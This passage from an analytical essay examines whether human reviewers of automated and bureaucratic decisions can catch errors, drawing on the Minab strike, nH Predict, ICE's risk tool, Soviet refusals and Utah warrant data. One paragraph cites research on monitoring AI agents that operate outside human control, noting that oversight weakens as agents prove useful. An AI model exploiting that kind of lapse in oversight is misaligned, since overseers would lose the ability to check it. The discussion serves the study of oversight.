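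Most real procedures lie somewhere between these cases. The chance that every reviewer misses a bad target is then

P(all miss) = s + (1 − s)mⁿ

Here *s* is the share of bad targets where no reviewer can see the problem because they all rely on the same record. *n* is the number of reviewers, and *m* is the probability that any one of them misses the problem with one of the remaining bad targets. Their mistakes on those remaining targets are independent. Adding reviewers shrinks *m*ⁿ but doesn't change *s*, so the group's miss rate can't fall below *s*.

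The table shows the percentage of bad targets that every reviewer misses. The middle column uses *s* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.5, so a single reviewer misses 70 per cent in all three columns.

| Number of reviewers | Independent evidence | Partly shared evidence | One shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 49 | 55 | 70 |
| 3 | 34 | 48 | 70 |
| 6 | 12 | 41 | 70 |
| 12 | 1 | 40 | 70 |

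When reviewers share some of their evidence, going from six reviewers to 12 stops less than one more bad target in 100. Adding a seventh reviewer who checks a separate source, such as a new satellite picture, would cut the share of bad targets that everyone misses from 41 to 29 per cent, even if that reviewer also missed 70 per cent of bad targets. This assumes that the new reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the others'. If the record also improved so that *s* fell to 0.2, two reviewers would catch as many bad targets as six did before.

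These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published an estimate of *s* for American targets. But the Minab reports suggest which checks could have used evidence other than the old entry. The 2019 analyst had seen the changes but could not affect the targeting database. Vetting would have re-examined the underlying intelligence, but it may not have happened. The civilian-harm team would have studied the surroundings, but planners did not involve it. The remaining lawyers, commanders and launch crews would normally work from the file they were given.

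That last point is an inference, because the published accounts do not describe what each person looked at. But it would explain how many competent people could approve the strike. A lawyer asked whether a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is a lawful target can apply the law correctly and say yes. The error is in the description of the building, and the lawyer may have no way to check it and may not consider checking it part of the job.

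The problem is older than AI. According to Straight Arrow News, the CIA gave the US military wrong targeting data in 1999 because of outdated maps and poor intelligence techniques, and an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people.

Shared evidence also prevents some mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and Maven exists partly to supply one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it brings together radar, drone and satellite data in a "common operating picture" of the battlefield. But any error in that picture reaches everyone who uses it. The military can keep the benefit of shared evidence if it assigns at least one reviewer to check the picture against evidence from other sources.

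### When reviewers count on one another

The calculation assumes that reviewers work just as carefully however many of them there are. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear weapons accidents, gave reasons to doubt this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which examined whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. He argued that people who know others are doing the same job may each do less of it, which he called "social shirking", and that an organisation that feels well protected may take bigger risks. He also argued that a single fault can defeat several safeguards at once, which is the problem when reviewers all rely on the same record.

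Suppose one reviewer, working alone, misses half of all bad targets. The institution adds five more reviewers, and all six relax so much that each now misses 90 per cent. Even if their mistakes are independent, about 53 per cent of bad targets will get past all six (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), slightly more than got past the one reviewer working alone.

But the drop in care has to be very large to cancel the benefit of extra reviewers. If each of the six missed 70 per cent, up from 50, they would together miss only 12 per cent. Social shirking is therefore a weak argument against adding reviewers who have evidence of their own. Shirking is more serious when reviewers share a record, because extra reviewers then add little to offset the loss of care. A reviewer might also skip a quick independent check, such as opening a recent map, assuming that a colleague has done it.

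None of the officials' published accounts shows that lawyers or commanders checked the Minab strike less carefully because they were relying on one another, though there is some evidence that staff relied on the software.

### The dispute over AI's role

Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, though it is unclear why. Anyone who expected this could make an omission error by assuming that no flag meant the record had passed a check.

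A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but added that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contracts describe them.

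The officials and Palantir could both be right, because software can work exactly as the contract requires while its users believe it does more. The contract may determine who is liable, but it would not have prompted anyone at Centcom to check the entry if they thought Maven had already checked it.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Their addition suggests that in February Maven did not make these checks, or made them less thoroughly.

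How much the new functions help will depend on their sources. If they only check for contradictions within the military's own record, they could pass an entry that is consistently wrong. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the record with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. That would add a separate source and lower *s*. It would also give staff a better reason to trust Maven when it flags nothing, which would be a problem for any building that the maps have wrong.

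Reports from March 2026 had mostly blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, possibly because of outdated data. According to Gizmodo, unnamed officials told the newspaper that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion, also from unnamed sources.

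Those reports appeared within weeks of the strike, when investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the wrong information had reached Centcom. They were largely about where the error came from. The classification was out of date years before anyone put it into Maven, so it makes little sense to blame the software for creating the error. The later accounts are about why nobody caught it. Even if AI did not cause the error, it may have made people less likely to notice it.

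CNN's account is harder to reconcile with over-reliance on AI. According to CNN, the databases contained a correct warning, and senior commanders overrode it because they were in a hurry. If anything, they trusted the computer system too little. Both accounts could still be true of different people. Staff who saw no alert in Maven might have assumed the targets were sound, while officers above them knew about the warnings and went ahead. It is not clear whether the warnings appeared in Maven.

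The two explanations call for different remedies. If staff missed the error because Maven showed no alert, an alert might have saved the school, but if commanders had already dismissed warnings, they could have dismissed the alert too. A stronger measure would be to block any target with an out-of-date entry until someone rechecks it, and not let the commander in charge waive the block.

That would take time. Suppose 500 of the first 1,000 targets had old entries and each took half an hour to check. The work would take 250 hours, so 25 people could do it in a ten-hour day. Finding 25 qualified people might be difficult if Shanahan is right about the state of the profession, and the delay could have lost the attackers the element of surprise. But buildings don't move, so the planners, unlike the Patriot crews, could have struck the targets backed by current intelligence first and left the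 doubtful ones until someone had checked them.

### The report that Congress has not seen

By early March, the preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was probably responsible, and the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported. Officials said an officer from outside Centcom led the investigation. According to lawmakers, that officer submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and Centcom has held it since.

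A second review did not take place. After a notable strike, DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence in the third stage of a battle damage assessment. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official told him the formal investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said the two could have happened at the same time.

The secrecy affects later strikes as well as accountability for this one. Cohen's sources said that Centcom had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. If other entries in the database were wrong for the same reasons, most of the people relying on them had no access to the best available account of how such errors go undetected.

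United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces may have led to the strike, but that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

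In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Officials had described the investigation as all but complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could still delay the deadline by not declaring the report complete. The Senate's draft is also meant to force the report's release. Congress was still negotiating the combined bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

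One of Cohen's sources gave a political reason for the missing DIA review. In 2025 the agency had done the same kind of assessment after American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, and its findings contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The White House and Hegseth were furious when the assessment became public, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. According to the source, senior leaders did not want that to happen again with Minab. The US official's explanation, that a fuller investigation had replaced the review, is less damning and may be correct. But any DIA analyst who did review the strike would know that Kruse had lost his job after the agency contradicted the president.

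## Reviewers who may refuse on paper but not in practice

Managers can give reviewers enough time, good information and a formal right to refuse, and still make refusals rare or useless. They can make reviewers less willing to refuse by punishing those who do or by making refusal take more work than agreement. They can also remove the answer a reviewer would have chosen, or get around a refusal by handing the case to someone more willing to approve it.

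### A target that punished disagreement

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, managed nursing-home rehabilitation for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay and set a likely discharge date. In 2022 the company told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 per cent, according to a report in the AI Incident Database based on documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or firing. One of them, named Lynch, said the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

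One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. STAT's summary of its investigation, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1 per cent target as an overall one, so the company may have averaged it over many patients. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. The target then allows ten extra days across all 50. One patient who catches an infection and needs ten more days uses up all ten. If a second patient also needs extra days, the case manager must get somebody else home early or risk losing the job.

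When some employees argued that patients needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). A case manager could therefore object, despite the risk, and still not change the decision.

UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. It also told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage, and that those decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of each member's plan. This may accurately describe the formal procedure, but it doesn't address the complaint about the target, because a prediction is more than a guide for employees who can lose their jobs for departing from it.

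The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let some claims proceed, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. The two sides were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth could raise when the families filed their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that August. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

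### Forms and defaults

Between 2014 and 2019, clerks at Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people at a computer, and the software gave each entry a score from 0 to 8, according to the digital-rights publication GISWatch. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. The clerks had to choose from answers that somebody else had written. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 set answers, according to Niklas in *Profiling the unemployed*. A clerk who heard a more complicated story had to pick the nearest one.

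About a third of unemployed people were assigned the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be given it. Local job centres could criticise profiling in the government's own evaluation, but this did not by itself change anyone's profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44 per cent of the centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent thought the system should change.

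The clerks had good reason for their doubts. *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traced discrepancies between the algorithm and the law to decisions made out of public view while the algorithm was being developed. The government later scrapped the system, partly because of a challenge from outside the job centres. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner had taken the rules to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use.

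Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain someone facing deportation. An officer asks dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, and the program originally recommended detention or release. The officer could accept or override its recommendation, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a lawsuit over the agency's records. In 2017 ICE removed the "release" recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security said the change was to comply with an executive order by President Trump that called for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

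ICE told critics that its staff could still overrule the program, and that the program could still advise on whether someone was eligible for bond. The officer's formal powers therefore stayed the same. But the NYCLU, the civil liberties group that brought the suit, points out that an officer now has to override the program manually to release anyone. Suppose an officer interviews 12 people in a day, four of whom should go home, and each override takes 15 minutes of paperwork. If the old program had recommended release for those four, the officer only had to agree. Releasing them now takes an extra hour, which the officer can avoid by detaining all 12.

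It is hard to say how many people ICE detained because of this change. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* says that ICE booked more than 43,000 people into detention in 2017, over three times as many as the year before. That can't be everyone ICE detained, because Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, put the total at more than 350,000 a year. Vice's figure probably covers only people with little or no criminal history. The executive order also applied to officers directly, so they might have released fewer people even with the old software.

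Many officers may not have wanted to release people anyway. ICE detained 80 per cent of those it arrested in the 2013 fiscal year, when the program could still recommend release, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015). Mandatory detention laws left officers no choice in some cases. But Koulish and Evans argue in *Punishing With Impunity* (2021) that officers' punitive use of detention also defeated attempts at reform from above. The Verge reported that the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders sued over what they called a secret no-release policy in New York. Restoring the "release" recommendation would make it easier for an officer to let someone go, but it would do little if the officer preferred detention.

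### Finding someone else to sign

At naviHealth, a case manager's objection went to a physician who could side with the algorithm. A superior can deliberately get around a refusal in a similar way, by passing the order from one official to the next until somebody signs. Extra reviewers then make a bad action easier to get approved, because the superior needs only one of them to agree.

If each of *n* officials would refuse a bad order with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of stopping it depends on the rule:

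- if every official must approve: 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ
- if any one approval is enough: *r*ⁿ

The table shows the percentage of bad orders stopped when each official would refuse 80 per cent of them.

| Officials available | All must approve | One approval is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 99 | 51 |
| 5 | more than 99 | 33 |
| 10 | more than 99 | 11 |
| 20 | more than 99 | 1 |

In a ministry with 20 authorised signatories, even conscientious staff would stop almost nothing under the second rule. In practice, though, the superior may run out of time before finding a willing official, and each refusal adds someone who might talk to a journalist. Requiring an outside decision before a refused case can go to another reviewer would also help, provided that the superior doesn't appoint the person who makes it.

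### Reviewers who want what their superiors want

A superior who chooses the reviewers may not need to search for one willing to approve. The political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players explains why these reviewers' approval means so little. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Tsebelis wanted to compare how easily different political systems can change policy, such as those in which a president and two chambers of parliament must all agree.

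Suppose the police may hold a suspect without charge for ten days, and a minister wants to raise the limit to 30. The minister would accept any limit closer to 30 than the current one, which means anything between 10 and 50. The police chief, who also has a veto, wants 20 days and so would accept anything between 10 and 30. Both would therefore accept a limit between 10 and 30, the range Tsebelis calls the "win set" of the status quo.

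Now the government adds a third veto player, a reviewer who prefers 25 days. The reviewer accepts anything between 10 and 40, so the range stays at 10 to 30. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". In this example, any reviewer whose preferred limit lies between the chief's and the minister's is absorbed, whatever the current limit is. A reviewer who wanted 12 days would accept only limits between 10 and 14, and one who wanted 10 would block any increase.

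The person who makes the proposal also matters. If the minister can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the minister can get a limit of almost 30 days from the absorbed reviewer, but less than 14 from the reviewer who wants 12. adambrown.info's *Tsebelis*, a set of notes on Tsebelis's 2002 book, gives the general rule that a new veto player either shrinks the win set or leaves it the same. Ten absorbed reviewers would therefore constrain the minister no more than one does.

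A leader who appoints loyal reviewers is trying to keep them from acting as an independent check. The file will still show ten independent approvals, and each reviewer may have read it carefully and honestly agreed with it. Loyal reviewers can still catch errors. In the police ministry imagined earlier, a loyal officer would save the baker but sign the editor's arrest, and nobody could tell he was loyal from the share of recommendations he changed.

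The theory applies only to people whose agreement a decision actually requires, so a reviewer whose superior can override every refusal is not a veto player. A veto also preserves whatever happens by default. Before 2017, an ICE officer could often release someone by accepting the program's recommendation, but afterwards accepting it meant detention.

Preferences are also hard to know in advance. An officer may share a leader's goals but refuse to kill for them, and the leader may learn this only after giving the order. Two Soviet cases show how much a refusal can depend on whether the person refusing must carry out the action personally, whether others refuse too, and how quickly a superior can replace that person.

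### A false alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations between the two countries were very tense. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors so.

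Petrov was catching an error, and his superiors had good reason to want the correct answer, since responding to an imaginary attack could have started a war. Disagreeing with the computer still took courage, because the satellites' designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals, and Petrov could not be sure that the computer was wrong.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Soviet and Russian nuclear weapons, disputes the many popular accounts that say Petrov saved the world. On his website, Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), he writes that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov's silence would not have stopped it. At least three more levels would have assessed the alarm, ending with the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. He adds that the Soviet Union had no policy of launching on warning alone. Its leaders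 would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate. Podvig's argument is more specific because it is based on how the Soviet command system worked, but a written procedure can't prove what frightened leaders would have done. Podvig himself says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

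A launch did not depend on Petrov, since he could not fire anything and the alarm could be passed on without him. As far as is recorded, nobody else at the centre had to refuse either, because his superiors gave no order to attack. They could have replaced him for the next shift, but hardly in the few minutes he had to judge the alarm. He had influence because his superiors wanted the information he could give them. He would have had much less if they had already decided to attack and needed only a pretext.

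### The Alpha unit in August 1991

On 19 August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Most historians regard Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB security service, as their real leader, according to Meduza's *Questions about the failed 1991 Soviet coup* (2021). Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, organised resistance from its parliament building, the White House. The plotters prepared to storm it with the help of Alpha, the KGB's elite anti-terrorist unit.

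The journalist David Satter writes in *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (Desk Russie, 2021) that no one doubted the building could fall within half an hour. But by the night of 20 August about 100,000 civilians surrounded it, and Alpha's members feared a massacre. They also remembered helping to attack a television tower in Vilnius that January, when fourteen Lithuanians and one member of the unit died. The KGB concealed Alpha's part in the attack, and no senior official came to the dead man's funeral. In August the unit told its commander that it would not join the assault.

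The plotters had correctly identified the building and the man, so checking the facts would not have given Alpha a reason to stop. According to The Irish Times' *KGB general who refused to obey orders and arrest Yeltsin*, a later report said all the commander's officers had agreed in a poll that the order was illegal.

In an interview covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*, Yeltsin said that superiors looking for someone willing to attack called in about 20 Alpha commanders one by one and threatened them with court martial and execution. All of them refused, and they refused again when their superiors gathered them in a gym. The attack slipped from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m., 10 p.m., 1 a.m. and then 3 a.m. If each commander had independently been 90 per cent likely to refuse, the chance of all 20 refusing would have been only about 12 per cent. But they shared the experience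 of Vilnius, and each could expect the others to refuse. That made it harder for the plotters to find one officer who would agree, whereas at Minab, reviewers who relied on the same record could all make the same mistake.

Storming the building required people to go in, and Alpha was refusing to do that work itself. The plotters had replacements nearby but could not get any of them to attack that night. Satter writes that army units and interior ministry troops could still have attacked. Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, one of the plotters, was stunned by Alpha's refusal, and then learned that three civilians had died in a clash with troops shortly after midnight. His aides warned of a "sea of blood", and he withdrew the army. The deputy interior minister, Boris Gromov, withdrew his troops too, and Kryuchkov cancelled the operation.

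Historians and participants disagree about how much Alpha's refusal mattered. Meduza says that Yazov never gave the order to begin the assault, so Alpha may have refused to take part in a planned operation rather than disobeyed a final command. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), published by the US Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that the crowds and the threat of bloodshed deterred Yazov, and that the military never mutinied. Commanders sent troops into Moscow as ordered, and nobody refused at the planning meeting for the attack, but the commanders balked at using those troops against the crowd.

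The refusers' own stories are also doubtful, because once the coup had failed, everyone involved had a reason to say they had resisted it. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, said he and his deputies refused an order on 19 August to arrest Yeltsin, according to The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011). But soon after the coup he testified that on 20 August he had thought the assault plan "a dubious idea" and kept his opinion to himself. Alpha's commander, Viktor Karpukhin, said he had tried from the beginning to avoid carrying out the orders, but other Alpha officers said he had at first meant to obey.

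The plotters had practical problems as well. In The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995*, the defence analyst Pavel Felgenhauer, who was at the White House, recalls tanks without ammunition and a major who had not slept for almost 40 hours. According to documents he saw later, paratroopers were supposed to clear a path through the crowd so that Alpha could take the building room by room. Without Alpha, the plotters would have had to rely on less specialised troops, and more people would probably have died. Alpha's refusal may therefore have mattered partly because it left Yazov with a bloodier plan, which he rejected. Yazov wanted to preserve the Soviet Union as much as the other plotters did, so under a theory based only on that goal, he would have counted as absorbed.

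In October 1993, during a conflict with parliament, Yeltsin himself ordered an attack on the White House. Grachev, who was by then defence minister, says in the National Security Archive's interview *The Army and the Putsch of 1993* that he had appointed friends to lead the air force, the army and other services, and was sure that none of them would betray him. A tank fired at the building and soldiers stormed it, killing many of the people inside. Felgenhauer writes that the troops used a plan similar to the 1991 plan, again with paratroopers and Alpha.

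They probably had other reasons to obey besides friendship. Officers may have thought the order justified, because Yeltsin was an elected president and his opponents had already attacked Moscow's television centre. Grachev had asked Yeltsin to put the order in writing. Yeltsin promised to but never did, and Grachev attacked anyway.

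## How to measure whether a review can stop anything

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is hard to measure because nobody sees the harm that a reviewer prevented. An office with no recorded disasters may have competent reviewers, an accurate machine or luck. Institutions therefore need indirect tests. Time logs and override rates are easy to collect but are weak evidence. Seeded errors (known wrong cases placed among real ones) and second opinions take more work but reveal more. Only a drill in which reviewers reject the machine's decisions can show whether a rejection stops them.

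Search warrants in Utah show what several of these tests can reveal. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone usually has to swear a written statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime. Utah's electronic system records when the judge opens and decides each application. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The applications came from officers rather than software, but the judges, like people who review machine decisions, had to approve or refuse what somebody else had proposed.

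### Time logs

A time log shows whether a reviewer had a case open long enough to read it. The median warrant review in Utah took about three minutes, and one approval in ten took 57 seconds or less. The median affidavit behind an approved warrant had 979 words, which would take just over four minutes to read at the typical adult speed for non-fiction of about 238 words a minute. But judges probably read faster than most people, and they can skip standard wording and the officer's qualifications. The facts of the case had a median length of 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read. A judge could therefore read the important parts in three minutes, so the median review time alone does not show that judges neglected their work.

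Comparing review time with document length in each case is more informative. If judges read what they sign, longer affidavits should take longer, but word count and review time were almost uncorrelated (0.07). But after the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the type of warrant and other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute. That pace is two and a half times ordinary reading speed, which suggests skimming.

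The fastest approvals are the hardest to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants in a minute or less, not counting drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits for these warrants were about as long as the others. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time "no-knock" search, in which police enter without announcing themselves. The affidavit gave nearly 2,700 words of facts, so the judge would have needed to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it.

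Judges spent a median of almost seven minutes on applications they refused and under three on those they approved. In principle, refusing could be quicker, since one missing element is enough. De Figueiredo and his co-authors think judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Part of the gap may be paperwork, because the measured time includes giving the reason required for a refusal.

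The Utah courts dispute the study. They say their own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). That average can be consistent with a median of three minutes. For example, if nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the median is three minutes and the average is 12. The study's own average was almost 23 minutes, which fell to nine when the researchers removed 17 extreme cases.

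The courts also say they pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers did not make the suggested corrections. One worry was that the software sometimes logged judges out halfway through a review, which could have made reviews look shorter than they were. The researchers found no sign of this, but they concede that their data would probably not show whether the clock had restarted.

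In most other ways, the log overstates how long judges spent reading. It counts all the time between opening a file and deciding, including time away from it, and it recorded a few reviews of more than 60 hours. A long review may also be careless, since people in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted wrong answers about as often with unlimited time as with 30 seconds. So although too little time is strong evidence that a review is nominal, having enough is only weak evidence of a working veto.

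Reviewers who know about the log can leave files open without reading them. de Figueiredo and colleagues warn that a compulsory timer might make officers wait longer without making judges read more. Asking reviewers how long they take is no more reliable. Judges who heard about the findings were shocked that any review could take less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend.

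### Override rates

Utah's judges approved about 93 per cent of applications at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew. These rates alone can't show whether the judges were rubber-stamping, because a perfect judge would also approve 98 of every 100 applications if 98 were sound.

Defenders of the judges usually argue that police screen out weak applications first. Officers learn what judges accept and have little reason to write an application that will fail. Prosecutors check some applications before a judge sees them, and probable cause is a low standard. The researchers accept that this may explain much of the approval rate, though they think hurried reviews also contribute.

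An override rate can still set a limit on how many errors reviewers catch:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

If a machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers override it in 2 per cent of cases, they catch at most 20 per cent of its errors, and only if every override is correct. If the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, reviewers with the same override rate could catch every error. An institution therefore needs a separate estimate of the machine's error rate to work out the maximum share of errors its reviewers could be catching.

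Nobody has such an estimate for Utah. If 10 per cent of first applications lacked probable cause, judges could have caught at most about two thirds of those, because they refused between 6 and 7 per cent of first applications. Using the final refusal rate of just under 2 per cent would lower the limit to about 19 per cent of the bad applications, but that would be unfair to a judge who refused a weak application and approved it once the officer had fixed it. One application went to a judge 17 times, but we can't tell how often officers fixed refused applications before resubmitting them, because the state does not keep the text of refused applications for long.

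The differences between judges are more informative. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80 per cent. Suppose two judges receive the same mix of applications, and one approves all of them while the other approves 80 per cent. Their error rates must add up to at least 20 per cent. For example, if the lenient judge is always right, the strict one wrongly refuses 20 per cent. Police screening can't explain the difference in approval rates, because both judges receive applications that police have already screened.

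The actual comparison between judges is imperfect. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty, so strict and lenient judges may not have seen the same mix of applications. The researchers also had to infer from shift patterns which judge had refused an application. They included any judge with more than 30 decisions, so chance may explain some of the variation between judges.

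Judges' professional backgrounds predicted how strict they were. The odds that a former prosecutor would approve an application were about 30 per cent lower than for other judges, although the researchers had expected former prosecutors to be lenient. An institution that wants strict reviewers should therefore measure what they do instead of guessing from their careers.

Override rates are also the easiest of these figures to manipulate. A manager who wants a rate of 5 per cent can tell staff to send back every twentieth file for a spelling mistake. The office will then look more independent, although it has not stopped any bad actions.

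### Seeded errors

With seeded errors, the institution knows the right answer in advance. The best-known example is *threat image projection*, the airport practice of adding fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the software records how screeners respond and shows them how well they are doing. They would otherwise seldom learn this, because real threats are so rare.

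A fairly small number of seeded errors can show that a review is very bad. Suppose an institution plants 60 errors and its reviewers catch none. If they caught 5 per cent of such errors on average, the chance of missing all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Their true catch rate is therefore probably below 5 per cent. If the institution planted only 10 errors and the reviewers missed them all, a true catch rate as high as 26 per cent would still be plausible.

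Judging individual reviewers takes much longer than judging them as a group. The average judge in the Utah study received 281 applications in almost three years. If one in 20 had been a seeded error, that judge would have seen about 14. A judge who missed all 14 might still have a true catch rate of up to 19 per cent.

Seeding a court's workload with false applications would also be riskier than projecting images of guns into airport bag scans. If a screener misses a projected gun, nobody is in danger because the gun isn't real. If a judge misses a false application, the judge authorises a search, and somebody would have to intercept the warrant before police used it. The same applies to arrests, benefit decisions and military targets. Mixing completed cases with altered copies in a separate exercise might be safer, but reviewers might guess that it was a test and take more care than usual.

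The catch rate applies only to errors like the planted ones, so planted cases of mistaken identity would not show whether an officer refuses unlawful arrests. Planting errors also makes bad cases more common, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The measured rate may therefore be higher than the rate once the institution stops planting errors.

Managers can inflate the results by choosing obvious errors for the test cases, and reviewers can inflate them by warning one another. An outside body could reduce both problems by writing the cases itself and varying them.

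Institutions should also repeat the test, because reviewers may become less careful after a good first result. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They concluded that operators review the output of AI agents less critically as the agents prove useful, and that monitors should therefore watch how people respond as well as what the agents do. The interviews don't measure how fast this happens, but repeated seeding could.

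### Telling bad cases from good ones

Reviewers could catch every seeded error by rejecting every case. A useful test must therefore also count how many good cases they reject. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes for an airport screener, who may stop or pass a bag that does or does not contain a threat. Signal detection theory combines these outcomes into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

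d′ = z(share of bad cases rejected) − z(share of good cases rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A reviewer who rejects bad and good cases equally often has a d′ of 0 and can't tell them apart.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 40 per cent of bad cases and 5 per cent of good ones. The two values of *z* are −0.25 and −1.64, so d′ is about 1.4. For a second reviewer, who rejects 5 per cent of bad cases and 4 per cent of good ones, the values are −1.64 and −1.75, so d′ is about 0.1. The table also includes a reviewer who rejects cases at random and one who is suspicious of nearly everything. The last column assumes that 100 of every 1,000 cases are bad.

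| Reviewer | Bad cases rejected (%) | Good cases rejected (%) | d′ | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 | 5 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nearly nominal | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Random | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Suspicious | 90 | 60 | 1.0 | 63 |

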